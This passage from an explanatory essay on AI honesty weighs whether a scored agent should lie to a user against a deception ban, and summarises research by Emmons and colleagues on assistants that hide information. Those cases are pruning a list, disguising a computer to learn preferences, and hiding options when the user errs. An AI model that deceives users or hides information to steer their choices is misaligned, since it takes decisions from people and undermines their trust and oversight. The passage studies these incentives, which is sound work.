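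One answer is to count Nadia's desire not to be deceived, which Parfit's Success Theory treats as a desire about her own life. If this desire has an intensity of *d*, honesty is worth 2 + *d* and the lie is worth 10 − *d*, so Piotr should be honest only if *d* is more than 4. Counting the desire makes deception less valuable, but lying can still be the best option when enough is at stake. If Nadia wanted the roses ten times as much, *d* would have to be more than 40.

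Piotr also has to know *d*, and ratings are a poor guide to it, since Nadia can complain only about the deceptions she discovers.

The other answer is to forbid deception whatever the scores. The agent then doesn't always do what scores best, and in this case the roses die 40 per cent of the time when a lie would have saved them. But Piotr no longer has to estimate *d*, and Nadia can believe him without knowing how much he thinks is at stake. If she knew that he lied whenever the stakes were high enough, she would have least reason to trust him when she most needed to. A ban also stops him deceiving someone who would rather not know, like the husband who prefers his wife to lie about an affair, so it may need an exception for people who have agreed to be deceived.

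It's harder to say exactly what a ban should cover. Friedl and colleagues distinguish honesty, which is accurately reporting what you believe, from truthfulness, which is saying what is true. If a weather station's wind gauge has jammed and an AI weather reporter has no way of knowing, it can honestly report no wind during a gale. An agent therefore can't always follow a rule that every statement must be true. It can follow a rule that requires honesty, but checking that it has done so means knowing what it believes, which is the problem of the diamond again.

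A ban on false statements would also allow Piotr's vague letter about the late spring, since every sentence in it could be true. The developers could go further and forbid the agent to hide anything relevant, but that would sometimes make it less useful to the people it works for.

### When an assistant with the same goals hides something

Emmons and colleagues study assistants that want exactly what the person wants, though at first only the person knows what that is. In a case like the earlier CUDA one, sharing the person's goal removes the incentive to hide errors. The assistant tries to install CUDA, which works half the time, and can turn on a log that shows whether it worked. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is there and −2 if it isn't. Without the log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't, and gets 0. With the log, she runs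 it only when the installation has worked, which gives her 0.5 on average. The assistant therefore turns on the log, even though it will show the assistant's failures.

But the assistant can still do better by *interfering* with what the user sees, which means giving her less information when it could have given her more without sacrificing anything else. Emmons and colleagues find three conditions under which this happens.

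The assistant may know something that it can tell the user only by interfering with what she sees. Suppose she asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with her other software. If it can only remove items from the list, it should remove the versions that won't work. If she knows how the assistant chooses what to remove, she can learn from the shortened list which versions work, which she couldn't have learned from the full list. She would seem to have lost information only if we looked at the list without considering how the assistant shortened it. The assistant has no need to interfere if it knows nothing that she doesn't, or if it can tell her directly.

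The assistant may also need to find out what she wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers built for ordinary processing. The assistant will later have to choose for her between one of this kind and one built for graphics, without knowing which she prefers. It can disguise one of the two computers as a graphics machine and see which she picks. This is much closer to a lie than the shortened list is, and it does her a small disservice, because she can't choose between the real machines on their merits. It can still be worth doing if the later choice matters more. Letting the assistant talk to her doesn't remove this incentive. To remove it, she has to be able to tell the assistant what she prefers, or to signal it through her choice even when she would otherwise choose differently.

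The remaining condition is that she makes mistakes. Suppose a command has two settings. The right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the wrong one is worth nothing. A long manual page lists the exact values, while a short summary shows only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model of human error, in which people are more likely to choose wrongly when the options seem close in value. With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average, and she picks it about 98 per cent of the time. With the manual, she picks it 99.9 per cent of the time when it's worth 7, but only 73 per cent of the time when it's worth 1. She gets about 3.93 on average with the summary and about 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant should hide the manual.

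The difference is small, but it can grow as people make more mistakes. In a simulation, Emmons and colleagues had a person choose among five products after an assistant had hidden some of them. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding every product but one, which made the choice for her, even though it had less information about the products than she did. When she chose more carefully, hiding too many gave worse results because it kept her from using what she knew. An assistant that shares her goals but estimates that her judgement is poor therefore has an incentive to take decisions away from her. If it underestimates her, she is worse off, and she may not notice because she never sees what it has hidden.

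An assistant that shares someone's goals therefore has no incentive to fake success, but it still has some reasons to control what she sees. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could tell people when they are hiding something and let them override that. This would work well for the list and the manual, where she loses little by knowing there is more to see. It wouldn't work for the disguised computer, because she'd have no reason to pick a graphics machine she knew didn't exist. The assistant would do better to ask her which kind she prefers, although asking about many such decisions could become a nuisance.
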